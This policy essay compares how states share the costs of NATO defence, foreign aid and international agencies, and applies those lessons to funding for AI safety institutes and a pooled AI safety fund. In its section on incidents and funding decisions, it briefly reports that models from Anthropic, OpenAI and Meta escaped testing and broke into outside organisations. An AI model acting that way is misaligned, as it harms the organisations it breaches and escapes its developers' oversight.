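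American pressure is harder to assess because Washington has complained about its allies' spending for most of NATO's history, both when European budgets were falling and when they were rising. Its recent threats are more specific. In June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and said that America's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether others met their targets. The dues are a weak threat because NATO's common funds came to about $5.2 billion in 2025 and the United States pays 14.9% of them, less than a thousandth of its defence budget. Withdrawing troops would matter far more. No study has yet separated the effect of these threats from that of the war, and the sharpest threats came after European budgets had begun to rise quickly.

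### What carries over to AI safety

The warning about comparing levels of spending applies to AI. The United States and Britain have leading AI companies or long-established security agencies, and would probably spend more on testing models than Kenya even if no other country had an institute. Testing whether countries respond to foreign institutes would take many more years of budget data than exist. Plümper and Neumayer had 395 observations, while the AI institutes could supply about thirty at most, too few to detect an effect of 0.016% a year.

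If governments respond to each other's AI safety budgets as weakly as NATO allies respond to each other's armies, a state can spend more without others cancelling out much of its effort. That assumption is optimistic, because NATO members had armies before the alliance existed and would want some army even if their allies were generous. A government with no AI safety institute is deciding whether to start one, and it may decide that foreign testers make it unnecessary. The budgeting habits that slowed free riding in NATO would then make it harder to catch up later, because a ministry with no testing budget this year is unlikely to have a large one next year.

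George and Sandler's comparison of categories gives a more useful prediction, that free riding should be strongest where one state's purchase can replace another's. Evaluation software and tests of widely sold models resemble equipment, since any government can use the results. Secure facilities, staff with security clearance and tests of a country's own power grid are more like infrastructure. On this reasoning, a state that relies on others would cut back first on general model testing, though nobody has yet measured this.

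Distance cannot serve as a weight in regressions on AI safety funding as it does in the NATO equations, because a model released in California reaches Nairobi as quickly as London. Researchers would need other weights, perhaps based on which institutes share findings or whose tests cover the models a country uses. A regression that gives weight to the wrong partners could miss free riding altogether.

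The coefficient would also mean different things for different types of good. NATO's conventional forces roughly add up, so a negative response to allies' spending indicates free riding. With a weakest-link good such as checks on chip controls, states would tend to raise or cut their efforts together, which produces a positive coefficient even when everyone is doing too little. A study that found no negative response in this area would therefore not show that states were doing enough.

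NATO's experience with pledges applies only partly to AI safety. Becker's result suggests that governments can get one another to spend more without penalties if they can see what each has promised and check it. NATO had a common definition of defence spending and decades of accounts, yet three governments that had reported meeting a target turned out to have missed it. AI safety has no common definition of spending and no comparable accounts, and a spending target would give governments one more reason for safetywashing.

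## Whether nearness to a threat raises contributions

The Baltic states' heavy defence burdens suggest that allies near Russia pay more than allies far from it. Threat proximity is a state's exposure to the danger that a shared good guards against. Defence researchers usually measure it by distance to the enemy or by the length of a state's exposed borders.

### Two opposite effects

In the Olson–Zeckhauser model, a state contributes more when it fears an enemy more, which gives a safer ally a reason to contribute less.

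Suppose two states each have wealth of 60 and would each spend a tenth of it on protection if alone. In the earlier example each gave about 3.2, for a total of 6.3. Now a hostile neighbour makes one of them want to spend 11% instead. If $g_E$ is the exposed state's contribution and $g_S$ the safer state's, then

$$g_E = 0.11 \times 60 - 0.89\,g_S \qquad g_S = 0.1 \times 60 - 0.9\,g_E$$

The exposed state now gives 6.3 and the safer one only 0.3. The total rises to 6.6, so almost all of the exposed state's extra contribution has replaced what its ally would have given. If the threat had alarmed both states equally, each would have given 3.5, for a total of 7.0.

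These swings are larger than they would be in any real alliance, because the example leaves out private benefits. The two effects also need separate tests. Researchers test whether exposed states pay more by comparing burdens with some measure of danger. To test whether safer states rely on them, researchers must examine how the safer states respond when exposed states raise their budgets.

### Whether exposed allies pay more

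Waszkiewicz and Taksás (2023), in *Military Spending Among European NATO Members*, studied 21 states that belong to both NATO and the EU. For each year they ranked the states by military spending as a share of GDP and by their score on the Global Peace Index, where a higher score means a less secure country. The rank correlation was 0.38 in 2014, just short of significance at the 5% level. It reached 0.71 in 2017 and was 0.56 in 2020.

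They then split the states into a western group and an eastern group of former Soviet republics, former Soviet satellites, Slovenia and Croatia. An asterisk marks correlations significant at the 5% level.

| Year | Western states | Eastern states |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.68* | 0.34 |
| 2016 | 0.43 | 0.67* |
| 2017 | 0.57 | 0.87* |
| 2018 | 0.46 | 0.87* |
| 2019 | 0.31 | 0.78* |
| 2020 | 0.37 | 0.74* |

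The western states' average insecurity score worsened more than the eastern states' after 2015, but their spending did not follow it.

The index is a poor measure of fear of Russia. Internal peace makes up 60% of the score, and one indicator is military spending as a share of GDP, which builds in some correlation. That flaw affects both groups, so it does not explain why they diverged. The western figures are also less reliable, because only nine of the ten western states had scores and Waszkiewicz and Taksás counted the Netherlands twice to reach ten.

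The spending figures are more convincing. Waszkiewicz and Taksás give averages for 2009–2020 and 2015–2020, from which one can calculate the average for 2009–2014.

| Country | Defence share of GDP, 2009–14 (%) | 2015–20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 0.86 | 1.74 |
| Latvia | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Romania | 1.29 | 1.71 |
| Estonia | 1.80 | 2.08 |
| Poland | 1.81 | 2.05 |
| Hungary | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| Germany | 1.23 | 1.21 |
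| Spain | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Portugal | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Slovenia | 1.28 | 1.00 |

All the states with large increases border Russia or Ukraine. Slovenia, which is in the eastern group but far from both, cut its spending. Some of the rise in Latvia and Lithuania was probably recovery from the deep cuts they made in the recession after 2008. Hungary borders Ukraine but raised its spending only a little, so a government's own view of the danger matters as well as its location.

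Exposure may also explain part of what looks like small allies exploiting large ones. Between 2009 and 2019, the rank correlation between an ally's GDP and its defence share was significant only in 2012. Controlling for income per head makes it significant in seven of the eleven years, but it loses significance again after also controlling for the length of exposed borders. Big countries tend to have long borders and coastlines to guard. However, border length is a better measure of the cost of guarding territory than of danger.

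### Whether allies respond to changes in the threat

If nearness matters because of Russia, allies closer to Moscow should react more strongly when Russian military spending rises. Runje and Kotarski (2026), in *Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future*, tested this on NATO members from 1990 to 2019. They divided the logarithm of Russian military spending by the distance from each ally's capital to Moscow. Vilnius is about 800 km from Moscow and Lisbon about 3,900 km, so in this measure the same rise in Russian spending counts nearly five times as much for Lithuania as for Portugal.

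Their regressions, like the earlier NATO ones, compare each ally with itself over time. They also remove anything that affected all allies in a given year, so they test only whether increases in Russian spending affected nearby allies more than distant ones. There was no sign of this. The coefficient was between 0.001 and 0.006 in five versions of the equation and was never distinguishable from zero. George and Sandler also found little positive reaction to Russian spending in their study of NATO budgets from 1991 to 2022.

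Runje and Kotarski suggest three reasons. Russian spending changes for every ally at once, so controlling for common shocks removes most of that variation. Distance to Moscow ignores the reach of ships and aircraft, and the Russian forces in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Defence budgets also adjust slowly. Another possible reason is that Russia's budget is the wrong measure of danger. Its military spending fell sharply in 2017, while the Baltic states kept raising theirs, with the annexation of Crimea still recent.

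An ally with 10% more exposed border did spend more on defence, by between 2.1% and 2.5%. Runje and Kotarski count a border as exposed if it is coastline or adjoins a country outside NATO, so an ally's exposed border shrinks when a neighbour joins. Germany's borders with Poland and the Czech Republic, for example, stopped counting in 1999. The result therefore mostly reflects interior allies spending less than they otherwise would have once new members took over the outer frontier. They may have spent less because they were safer or because they were relying on the newcomers' armies, and the regression cannot separate the two.

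### Whether distant allies lean on the front line

George and Sandler tested this more directly in *NATO defense demand, free riding, and the Russo-Ukrainian war in 2022*. They gave more weight to the spending of allies that were near or bordered Russia and Ukraine, instead of weighting allies by how close they are to one another. Palaios, Triantafillou and Zombanakis (2023), in *Net spills among NATO allies*, summarise the result as showing that allies free rode on those closest to Russia, but that this became less common as the Russian threat grew.

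This fits the worked example, but the sums are probably too small for the example to apply literally. The five European allies that then had a land border with Russia (Norway, Poland and the Baltic states) spent about $21 billion on defence in 2019, roughly 2% of NATO's total. That could not have replaced much of France's army. Front-line states may have raised their budgets in years when others cut theirs for unrelated reasons, such as a recession or a feeling of safety.

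Palaios and colleagues estimated how much changes in one ally's equipment spending helped predict changes in another's, using seven allies from 1971 to 2022. They concluded that members contribute actively to the alliance only in crises. The northern European members in the sample were net contributors and the southern members were net receivers. None of the seven has a land border with Russia, so the study is better evidence about crises than about nearness.

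Crises seem to narrow the gap in defence spending between states near a threat and those farther away. Western European allies barely reacted between 2015 and 2020, when the war was confined to eastern Ukraine, but nearly all of Europe raised its spending quickly after the full-scale invasion of 2022, though the states nearest Russia still bear the heaviest burdens. A moderate threat may therefore raise spending only in nearby states, while a severe one raises it in all states by different amounts.

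An ally that spends little on defence because it feels safe is not free riding, and the Atlantic Council has defended European allies on this ground. Waszkiewicz and Taksás, by contrast, label 18 of the 21 states they studied free riders because those states spent less than 2% of GDP on defence.

### What nearness could mean for AI

Distance matters little for AI, but at least four other factors could make a state more exposed, and not all of them predict higher spending on safety.

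The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so an accident during development would probably happen there first. But a host state also earns the most from the industry and loses the most from delaying it. A front-line state such as Estonia is not comparable, because it does not profit from the Russian army. Although hosting developers makes a state better able to contribute, it may not make the state more willing to do so.

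Dependence on foreign models exposes a state to another government's decisions. Britain experienced this when its testers lost access to new American models in September 2026. A month later its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced new spending, saying "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The package included money for British AI companies and chip design as well as for testing. A government that feels dependent can test foreign models more thoroughly or try to build its own, but only testing clearly adds to a public good. Dependence could therefore raise a state's AI spending without raising its contribution to AI safety by much.

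Infrastructure is the closest parallel to an exposed border. A country whose hospitals, banks and power grid run on connected software has more to lose from an AI-assisted cyber attack than one that still relies on paper. If the pattern Runje and Kotarski found in NATO carried over, this lasting exposure would predict spending better than yearly changes in the threat, but no one has tested that for AI. Much of the money would also go to protecting the state's own systems, as with the new British centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so other countries would get only part of the benefit.

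Finally, a government may feel nearer to the threat after a recent incident. This is the only one of the four with a dated record to check.

### Incidents and funding decisions in 2025 and 2026

The most serious run of incidents began in July 2026. On 31 July, ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during testing, and that OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents the week before. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). By 11 August, breaches involving Meta's AI had also come to light, and the three companies had reportedly used the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). On 26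 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

The table lists these events alongside decisions by five governments. It also includes an earlier warning, Anthropic's disclosure that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations.

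| Date | Incident or warning | Government decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 January 2025 | | India and France announce AI safety institutes |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic discloses the espionage campaign | |
| 25 November 2025 | | Australia announces an AI safety institute |
| 25 June 2026 | | A US House committee advances a bill to authorise funding for the American testing centre |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins by their models | |
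| 11 August 2026 | Reports add Meta and a shared testing vendor | |
| 26 September 2026 | Report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation | |
| 24 October 2026 | | Britain announces an extra £120 million for its institute |
| 12 November 2026 | | Latest Senate committee draft of the 2027 bill that funds the centre's parent department |

Britain best fits the idea that incidents prompt contributions. Its announcement came twelve weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave the incidents during testing as background. But the announcement also came about a month after the loss of access to American models, so the date fits a response to dependence equally well. The government timed it for the annual Budget on 28 October, when it would have announced new spending anyway. The largest security item was for biological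 threats, whereas the July incidents involved hacking.

In the United States, the home of all three companies, the main step towards funding came before the incidents. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced its bill about a month before the disclosures. That bill would authorise spending, but Congress has to provide the money in a separate one. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is time-stamped 12 November, but its first page still gives June as the month of its introduction, so work on it began before the incidents.

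Australia announced its institute twelve days after Anthropic's disclosure, which is too short a time for a government to design and fund one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Australia had already promised to work with other countries' institutes, so the idea was at least a year and a half old. India and France announced their institutes within a day of each other, and no comparable incident had just happened. Both governments were about to chair an international AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and that deadline explains their timing better than fear does.

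### Why the dates cannot show cause

Warnings about AI are now so common that almost any decision will follow one. If serious incidents came at random at an average of six a year, the chance that at least one fell in the twelve weeks before a given announcement would be

$$1 - e^{-6 \times 12/52} \approx 75\%$$

If such news came at random about once a month, the chance of some falling within any twelve-week period would be 94%. Britain's twelve-week gap is therefore what we would expect even if its Treasury had ignored the news.

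Causation can also run the other way. The July break-ins happened while companies were testing their models, and a company that tests more will probably discover more failures. Government spending on testing may therefore increase the number of incidents. More capable models could also cause both trends, by creating new dangers and by convincing ministers that AI deserves a larger budget. A minister who already wanted the money may then cite the latest incident to justify it.

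Comparing countries would help, but every government learned of the July incidents at the same time. Runje and Kotarski had the same difficulty with Russian spending. A useful study would need to measure each state's exposure before July 2026, for example by its reliance on the affected models, and then check whether the more exposed states raised their next budgets more than the others did. It would also need the budgets those states had planned in June, which governments rarely publish.

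## How aid donors share costs: earmarked, pooled and assessed money

In 2025 the United States cut its foreign aid by 56.9% after inflation, the largest reduction any donor has made in a single year. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), 26 of the 34 countries in its donors' group reduced their aid that year. Its figures imply that the donors other than the United States together gave 8% to 9% less. Germany became the largest donor for the first time, although it cut its own aid by 17.4%. If other rich countries had been giving less because the United States gave so much, their aid should have started to rise.

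The other donors' cuts may have had little to do with the American one. Alonso (2025) notes that most of the European governments that announced cuts said they had to repair their public finances or put national strategic interests first. A government short of money might have cut even more if the United States had kept paying. But with large-scale free riding, the other donors would have given more when the United States gave less. In the earlier example of two unequal states, the small one replaces a fifth of what the large one stops giving. At that rate, the other donors would have given about $8 billion more, but they gave about $13 billion less.

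Ukraine was the exception. American aid to Ukraine fell by 91.1%, but 23 countries in the group gave Ukraine more than the year before, and the EU's institutions raised their aid by 65.2% to $34.6 billion. Over the same year, aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 23%. Europeans filled the gap in Ukraine because a Russian victory threatened their own safety much more than cuts to African aid did. The rise overstates their sacrifice, though, because about $20 billion of the EU money came through a G7 loan scheme that is meant to be repaid from the profits on frozen Russian assets.

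### Whether donors give less when others give more

Researchers have looked for a pattern over decades, because one year is not enough to establish one. *Of Donor Coordination, Free-Riding, Darlings, and Orphans* (Davies and Klasen, 2013) examines what 21 donors gave to 52 recipient countries between 1988 and 2007. Its regression resembles the NATO ones, but each observation is one donor's aid to one recipient in one year, and the main variable is the average aid that the other 20 donors gave that recipient.

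As with NATO budgets, a donor that gives less when others give more could be free riding or following an agreed division of labour. Donors may give more when others do because they all favour well-governed countries, share a strategic interest in a place, or don't want to lose influence there. If each donor cared only about its own former colonies, it would hardly respond to what others gave.

When other donors' average aid to a country rose by 1%, a donor gave that country about 0.36% more. The five largest donors led and the rest followed. Weighting donors by GDP or population hardly changed the estimate, but weighting them by how similarly they voted at the United Nations made it insignificant.

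Some details weaken the result. The estimate stayed positive but became insignificant once Davies and Klasen allowed for anything that affected all donors in a given year. To separate cause from effect, they used the other donors' size and distance from the recipient, but the full set of these variables failed a standard test of validity. Their published version, *Darlings and Orphans* (2019), concludes that donors herd, mainly within the same year. It finds the strongest effect for popular recipients, whereas the 2013 version found it for neglected ones.

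The test also looks at where aid goes, not how much a donor gives in total. A ministry with a fixed budget that follows the Americans into Ghana has to give less somewhere else. Donors could therefore all be following one another from country to country while total aid stayed too low. An earlier study by Mascarenhas and Sandler looked at donors' total aid and at aid to whole regions. It also found that donors mostly gave more when others did, but as Davies and Klasen point out, it did not control for donors' shared motives.

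Rivalry may explain some of the herding. In *Why Donors of Foreign Aid Do Not Coordinate*, Fuchs, Nunnenkamp and Öhler (2013) compared the five largest donors in pairs, using data from the early 1970s onwards. They measured overlap by dividing the smaller of two budget shares by the larger. If Japan spends 4% of its aid budget in a country and Germany spends 1%, the overlap is 0.25, and if either spends nothing there, it is 0. They treated a large overlap as a failure to coordinate and found that competition for export markets was a major cause. They found weaker evidence that donors also compete for political support.

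Donors that compete for exports seek a private return from aid, as states do when they pay for their own AI testers. This competition makes them give, but it also makes them concentrate their aid in the same places.

### Whether small donors exploit large ones

Paying into a shared AI safety fund is more like funding an international body than giving aid to another country, because the money supports something that serves all the donors. *Donor Funding of Multilateral Aid Agencies* (Addison, McGillivray and Odedokun, 2003) examines how 22 donors financed the UN agencies, the World Bank, the regional development banks and similar bodies between 1970 and 2000. Its averages for 1970–99 show how far donors' burdens were out of line with their incomes.

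| Donor | Share of the group's GDP (%) | Share of grants to international aid bodies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 38.5 | 22.0 |
| Japan | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Germany | 10.8 | 12.9 |
| United Kingdom | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Australia | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Sweden | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Denmark | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Norway | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Addison and colleagues estimated that a donor with a 10% larger share of GDP provided only about a 7% larger share of the money, after allowing for income per head, overall generosity and other factors. This is the reverse of the exploitation hypothesis. Right-wing governments gave less. Membership of the EU, which has its own aid programme, did not seem to reduce what countries gave to other bodies.

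The result depends heavily on a few generous small countries and one very large, less generous one. In 2025 only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the UN's target of 0.7% of national income. These countries may value aid more than others do, but the Olson–Zeckhauser model still does not explain the pattern well, since even if Norway values aid highly, it would rarely place a higher absolute value on it than the United States. Addison and colleagues found one important exception, the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, whose donors negotiate their shares. Contributions to IDA rose about in line with GDP or slightly faster.

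The St. Louis Fed's *Determinants of Foreign Aid to Ukraine* (2026) found that the size of a country's economy did not predict how much of its GDP it gave to Ukraine, but being in Europe and being an American ally both did. The 31 European countries in the sample gave an average of 0.77% of GDP between 2022 and 2025, while the ten others gave 0.18%. Denmark gave about 3% and the United States 0.56%. *Supporting Ukraine Militarily* (Kanniainen and Lehtonen, 2025) attributes the generosity of the small Baltic and Nordic states to what they expect to happen if Russia wins and to their doubts about whether NATO would defend all its members.

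In *Burden-Sharing in Action*, Kuokštytė and Kuokstis used monthly and quarterly data on aid to Ukraine to test whether governments free ride on each other's contributions or follow each other's lead. They emphasise following, with neighbours and major allies as the likely leaders. Their earlier study of NATO budgets over 46 years found slow, mild free riding, so the same governments may behave differently in an emergency. But, as in the NATO studies, governments that react to the same news can appear to be following each other.

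The way governments raised the money also affected how evenly they shared the cost. In 2022 about half of Europe's financial and humanitarian aid to Ukraine came through the EU, and by 2025 the share was almost 90%, according to idw's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026). Member states now share the cost of this EU aid roughly in proportion to GDP. Military aid still depends on separate national donations and is shared far less evenly. France, Germany and Britain gave more in 2025, but idw reported that Italy gave 15% less than in 2022–2024 and that Spain gave no new military aid.

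### One donor's million

International bodies receive money on four main kinds of terms. Suppose a body that tests AI models has a budget of £50 million and already plans to spend £600,000 of it on tests in one country's language. That country now has £1 million to give and cares most about those tests.

If a donor makes a core contribution, the governing board decides how to spend the money. A board that raised all its spending in proportion would spend £12,000 more on the language tests, so the donor would strengthen the body but get very little of what it most wanted.

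If the donor earmarks £1 million for the language tests, the body might keep 8% for administration and spend the other £920,000 as instructed. But the board can move the £600,000 it had planned to spend on the tests to other work. Spending on the tests then rises by only £320,000, and the rest of the donor's money has in effect become a core contribution. To prevent this, the donor would have to check what the board would have spent anyway, which is difficult.

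Pooled funding lies between earmarked and assessed money. Five countries might each pay £1 million into one account for AI safety testing in their five languages. The body running the fund could build the testing tools once and write one report instead of five. Each donor would have only about a fifth of the say over the work, and might be tempted to let the other four pay.

An assessed contribution is a required payment set by a formula. If the country's share is 2%, it owes £1 million towards the £50 million budget, and another £200,000 if the members vote to add £10 million. An extra pound of testing therefore costs it 2p, much as NATO's allies each paid only part of the price of a new pipeline. It can pay less only by falling into arrears, persuading the others to cut the budget or leaving.

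A member's share of the budget also affects how it votes. A country that pays 22% has far more reason to oppose an increase than one that pays 0.01%, so large payers often press for flat budgets and sometimes withhold their dues to get their way.

### Why donors earmark, and what it does to the work

*Which Donors, Which Funds* (Reinsberg, Michaelowa and Knack, 2015) examines how governments choose among the World Bank's trust funds, the separate accounts that the Bank manages for donors. A large fund spreads the cost among many donors, but a donor can more easily get its own preferences adopted in a small one. A government with strong views therefore has a reason to open another small fund, even when a large one exists for nearly the same purpose.

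Erin Graham, a political scientist, argued in *Money and Multilateralism* (2015) that earmarking also changes who governs an international body. Members decide together how to use money that is assessed or free of conditions, but each donor separately sets the conditions on its own earmarked money, so the members' collective vote matters less.

Visibility is another motive. *Donor Competition for Aid Impact, and Aid Fragmentation* (Annen and Moers, 2012) models donors that care about their impact relative to other donors. These donors spread their budgets across many recipients even when that wastes money, and they waste more when their budgets are similar in size. Donors of equal size also do badly in the Olson–Zeckhauser model, but because they give too little.

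Earmarking reduces one incentive to free ride, because the donor gets something that no other donor would have funded for it. It is less clear whether earmarked money replaces core money. Earmarking can bring in money that an international body could not otherwise get, since a health or environment ministry may be willing to pay for its own programme but not for a general budget. But a donor with a fixed budget for international bodies can earmark more only by giving less core money. Funding totals do not show which of these is happening. In 2025 core contributions to the UN fell by 27% while those to the World Bank rose by 6.4%, so donors were not abandoning core funding everywhere.

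*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) examined 7,571 projects that the World Bank and five other organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. Earmarked projects performed worse and were less cost-effective, which the researchers attribute to the extra reporting that donors demand. Donors might earmark money for harder projects, which would make earmarking look worse than it is. For the World Bank's projects, the researchers used a statistical method designed to deal with this problem, and the result held.

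Pooling aid is not always better for the people it is meant to help. *Foreign Economic Aid* (2005) shows in a model that when donors act together and take more responsibility for the poor, the recipient government does less for them. Cooperation always helps if donors can enforce contracts that tie aid to the government's actions, but it can do harm if they cannot. Similarly, if a pooled fund paid for AI monitoring in countries that have no testers, some of their governments might spend nothing on it themselves.

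### The WHO, the IAEA and the IPCC

The World Health Organization (WHO) gets only a small part of its budget from assessed contributions. In 2022–23 its members owed about $957 million, around 14% of an approved budget of $6.7 billion. Most of the rest was voluntary, and donors had tied the great majority of it to particular diseases, regions or programmes. Fighting polio attracted a lot of money, but it was harder to raise money to prepare for an unknown disease because no donor could point to what its money had achieved.

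In May 2022, after the Covid-19 pandemic had exposed the problem, the members agreed to aim to raise assessed contributions to half of the 2022–23 core programme budget by 2030–31. They approved 20% increases in 2023 and 2025. Although assessment stopped members from quietly giving less, they could still leave. In January 2025 the United States, which owed 22% of the assessed total and was also a major voluntary donor, announced its withdrawal, which took effect a year later. The members cut the planned 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

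The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies much more on assessed contributions to fund its safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards cost roughly €150 million a year, and nearly all members owe a share. The formula for each share starts from the UN's scale, which depends mainly on national income. For decades a separate arrangement, known as shielding, gave poorer members a discount on their safeguards contributions, until the members agreed in 2000 to phase it out.

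Shielding shifts part of poorer members' bills to richer members. Suppose poorer members would owe €20 million of a €100 million bill at the ordinary rate. Halving their share raises the richer members' bills from €80 million to €90 million, or by an eighth. In return, the agency can inspect in poor countries without their governments having to regard inspections as a cost. This suits a weakest-link good, for which the money has to reach the places least able to pay.

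The formula has not guaranteed enough money. From the mid-1980s until 2003, members held the agency's regular budget almost flat after inflation, though the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew greatly. A formula sets each member's share of the total, but members can still agree on a total that is too low. Some governments fill gaps by giving extra equipment, research and staff through voluntary support programmes, which also familiarise them with inspection methods.

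The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, relies on voluntary payments into a trust fund that usually spends less than 10 million Swiss francs a year. Scientists write the reports without pay from the panel, and the governments that host its working groups cover much of the staff cost. The United States had long been the largest contributor, giving about $2 million in a typical year. When the Trump administration stopped paying in 2017, President Macron of France promised that Europe would make up the difference, and Britain said it would double its contribution.

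Those governments could have paid more earlier but did not, which is consistent with free riding on the United States. Their later payments could also have been gestures, since the sums were small and the publicity was good. Nobody came close to filling the WHO's gap of hundreds of millions of dollars. A voluntary fund can probably survive the loss of its largest donor if a single government can afford to cover the shortfall.

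### Matching, replenishment rounds and thresholds

Aid donors have also developed ways of raising voluntary money that change what each gains by holding back.

A donor that offers matching promises to add to whatever others give. Take the two equal states from the earlier example, each with wealth of 60. Acting separately, they gave 3.2 each, for a total of 6.3, although the best total was 12. Now let each promise to add a pound to every pound that the other gives. A pound from either state buys two units, so each keeps giving until a unit is worth only 50p to it. That point is

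$$\frac{x}{9Q} = \frac{54}{9 \times 12} = 0.5$$

with each state paying 6 and the total at 12. With ten equal states, each pound would need nine pounds of matching to have the same effect.

A matching promise has to be believable, and it has to release money that would otherwise stay unspent. If a foundation would have given its £10 million anyway, offering it as a match changes nothing for a government that knows this. American law contains a more credible version, which since 2003 has limited the United States to 33% of all contributions to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. As long as Congress has set aside enough money, each extra dollar from other donors can therefore bring in about 50 cents from the United States, and each dollar they withhold can lose the fund about 50 cents of American money.

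Replenishment rounds bring donors together every few years to pledge money for the next period, which is usually three years for the World Bank's IDA. Pledging for several years at once protects a programme from one bad budget year. Donors also see each other's pledges, so a government that has always paid 5% of the total has to explain a drop to 2%.

But pledging can also reward a state for moving first. If one of the two equal states firmly announces that it will give nothing, the other does best by giving 6. The first state then gets almost the same protection as before without paying anything, and the total falls from 6.3 to 6. Negotiated shares limit this, because a donor that agrees to pay 5% of whatever the round raises cannot gain by announcing early. Donors can also make their pledges conditional on what others pledge.

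A minimum-participation threshold goes further and cancels the agreement unless enough states join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, could take effect only when at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the harmful chemicals had ratified it. The example of five equal states, each with wealth of 24, shows why a threshold matters. Acting separately, they provide 2.6 units in total. Suppose the states that sign an agreement choose the total that is best for them as a group, so that each pays 2.4. The others are free to choose what they pay, and they pay nothing. The table gives each state's welfare under the earlier formula.

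| States that sign | Total provided | Welfare of a signatory | Welfare of a state outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | – | 18.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 19.4 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 19.9 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 12 | 20.4 | – |

All five states do better if they all sign than with no agreement. But if the other four would carry on without it, each state does better still by staying out, getting 21.9 instead of 20.4. A member of a four-state agreement also gains by leaving, but this stops being true with three members. If one left, the other two would be worse off continuing than with no agreement, so they would give up and every state would return to 18.8. Without a threshold, the agreement would probably shrink to three members and provide 7.2 units.

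A threshold of five prevents this by making every state's signature necessary. But if one state refuses anyway, the other four would gain by ignoring the threshold and going ahead, and the holdout may count on that. Requiring all states to sign also lets any one of them block the agreement, which is dangerous if one does not want the good. The ozone treaty set its threshold partly by consumption because an agreement among many small consumers would have achieved little.

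### What to expect of a pooled AI safety fund

No pooled fund for AI safety has a record of contributions comparable to the WHO's or IDA's, so predictions about contributions to such a fund have to come from theory and from evidence on aid and defence. Those predictions depend on how the fund raises its money and what it buys.

Donors to a voluntary fund would probably earmark much of their money. Governments would readily pay for tests in their own language, defences for their own banks or research that brings work to their universities. They would be slower to pay for shared test methods, reserve computing power or staff on call for emergencies because, as with the WHO's preparations for an unknown disease, a donor cannot easily point to what it bought. The fund could reduce this problem by charging a fee on each earmarked grant to support its general work, but a high fee would drive some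 donors to set up their own projects.

Small rich countries with a tradition of generous aid, such as Norway and Sweden, might pay more than their share of GDP. This inference is weaker, because their ministries may not think of AI safety as aid, and aid ministries with falling budgets would have to take the money from something else. The states where leading AI companies are based have less reason to pool. They have their own testers and private access to the companies, and paying into a common fund would give other governments a say in work they now control alone.

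Those states' participation would still matter more than their money. A threshold based only on the number of members, or even their GDP, could produce a well-funded body with no access to the most advanced models. A sensible threshold would be based on where the developers and computing power are, as the ozone treaty's was based on consumption of ozone-depleting substances.

One proposal for a pooled body is the AI Safety Project, which Ho and colleagues suggest in their survey of possible international institutions. It would bring leading researchers and engineers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models for work on reducing AI risks. The main difficulties they expect are that the project might not get good enough access to models and might draw safety researchers away from companies where they could do more. Researchers who move from one safety job to another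 add nothing to the total amount of safety research unless the new job makes them more productive, so a government could pay for a large project and get little extra safety.

Ho and colleagues name two scientific collaborations as similar institutions, but the two are funded very differently. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, charges its member states in proportion to national income and spends the money centrally. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, receives much of its support as components from its members' own industries. Each ITER member gains skills and contracts at home, which gives it a private reason to contribute, but the parts have to fit together and delays in one country hold up the rest.

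An AI version of ITER might have one state lend chips, another send staff and a third provide secure buildings. This would suit states that are short of money but have other resources. It would also make burdens harder to compare, since members would have to agree on what a month's use of a chip or a month of an engineer's work is worth. Contributions to an AI version of CERN would be easier to account for, but the project would be harder to start because every member's finance ministry would have to accept a funding formula before seeing any results.

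Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, want foundations to pay for a prototype immediately instead of waiting for governments. The prototype would bring governments together as they write rules that may turn out to be incompatible, gather technical and legal experts, and publish what it learns. It could begin cheaply because it would focus more on coordination than on testing models.

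Limited funding constrains anything larger. Harris and Deb estimate that private American foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, and that about a third went to governance and policy. That is roughly $17 million a year for governance and policy, less than the $28 million that the American government's testing centre requested. Foundations have probably given more since then, but an international body that ran expensive tests on the latest models would need government funding.

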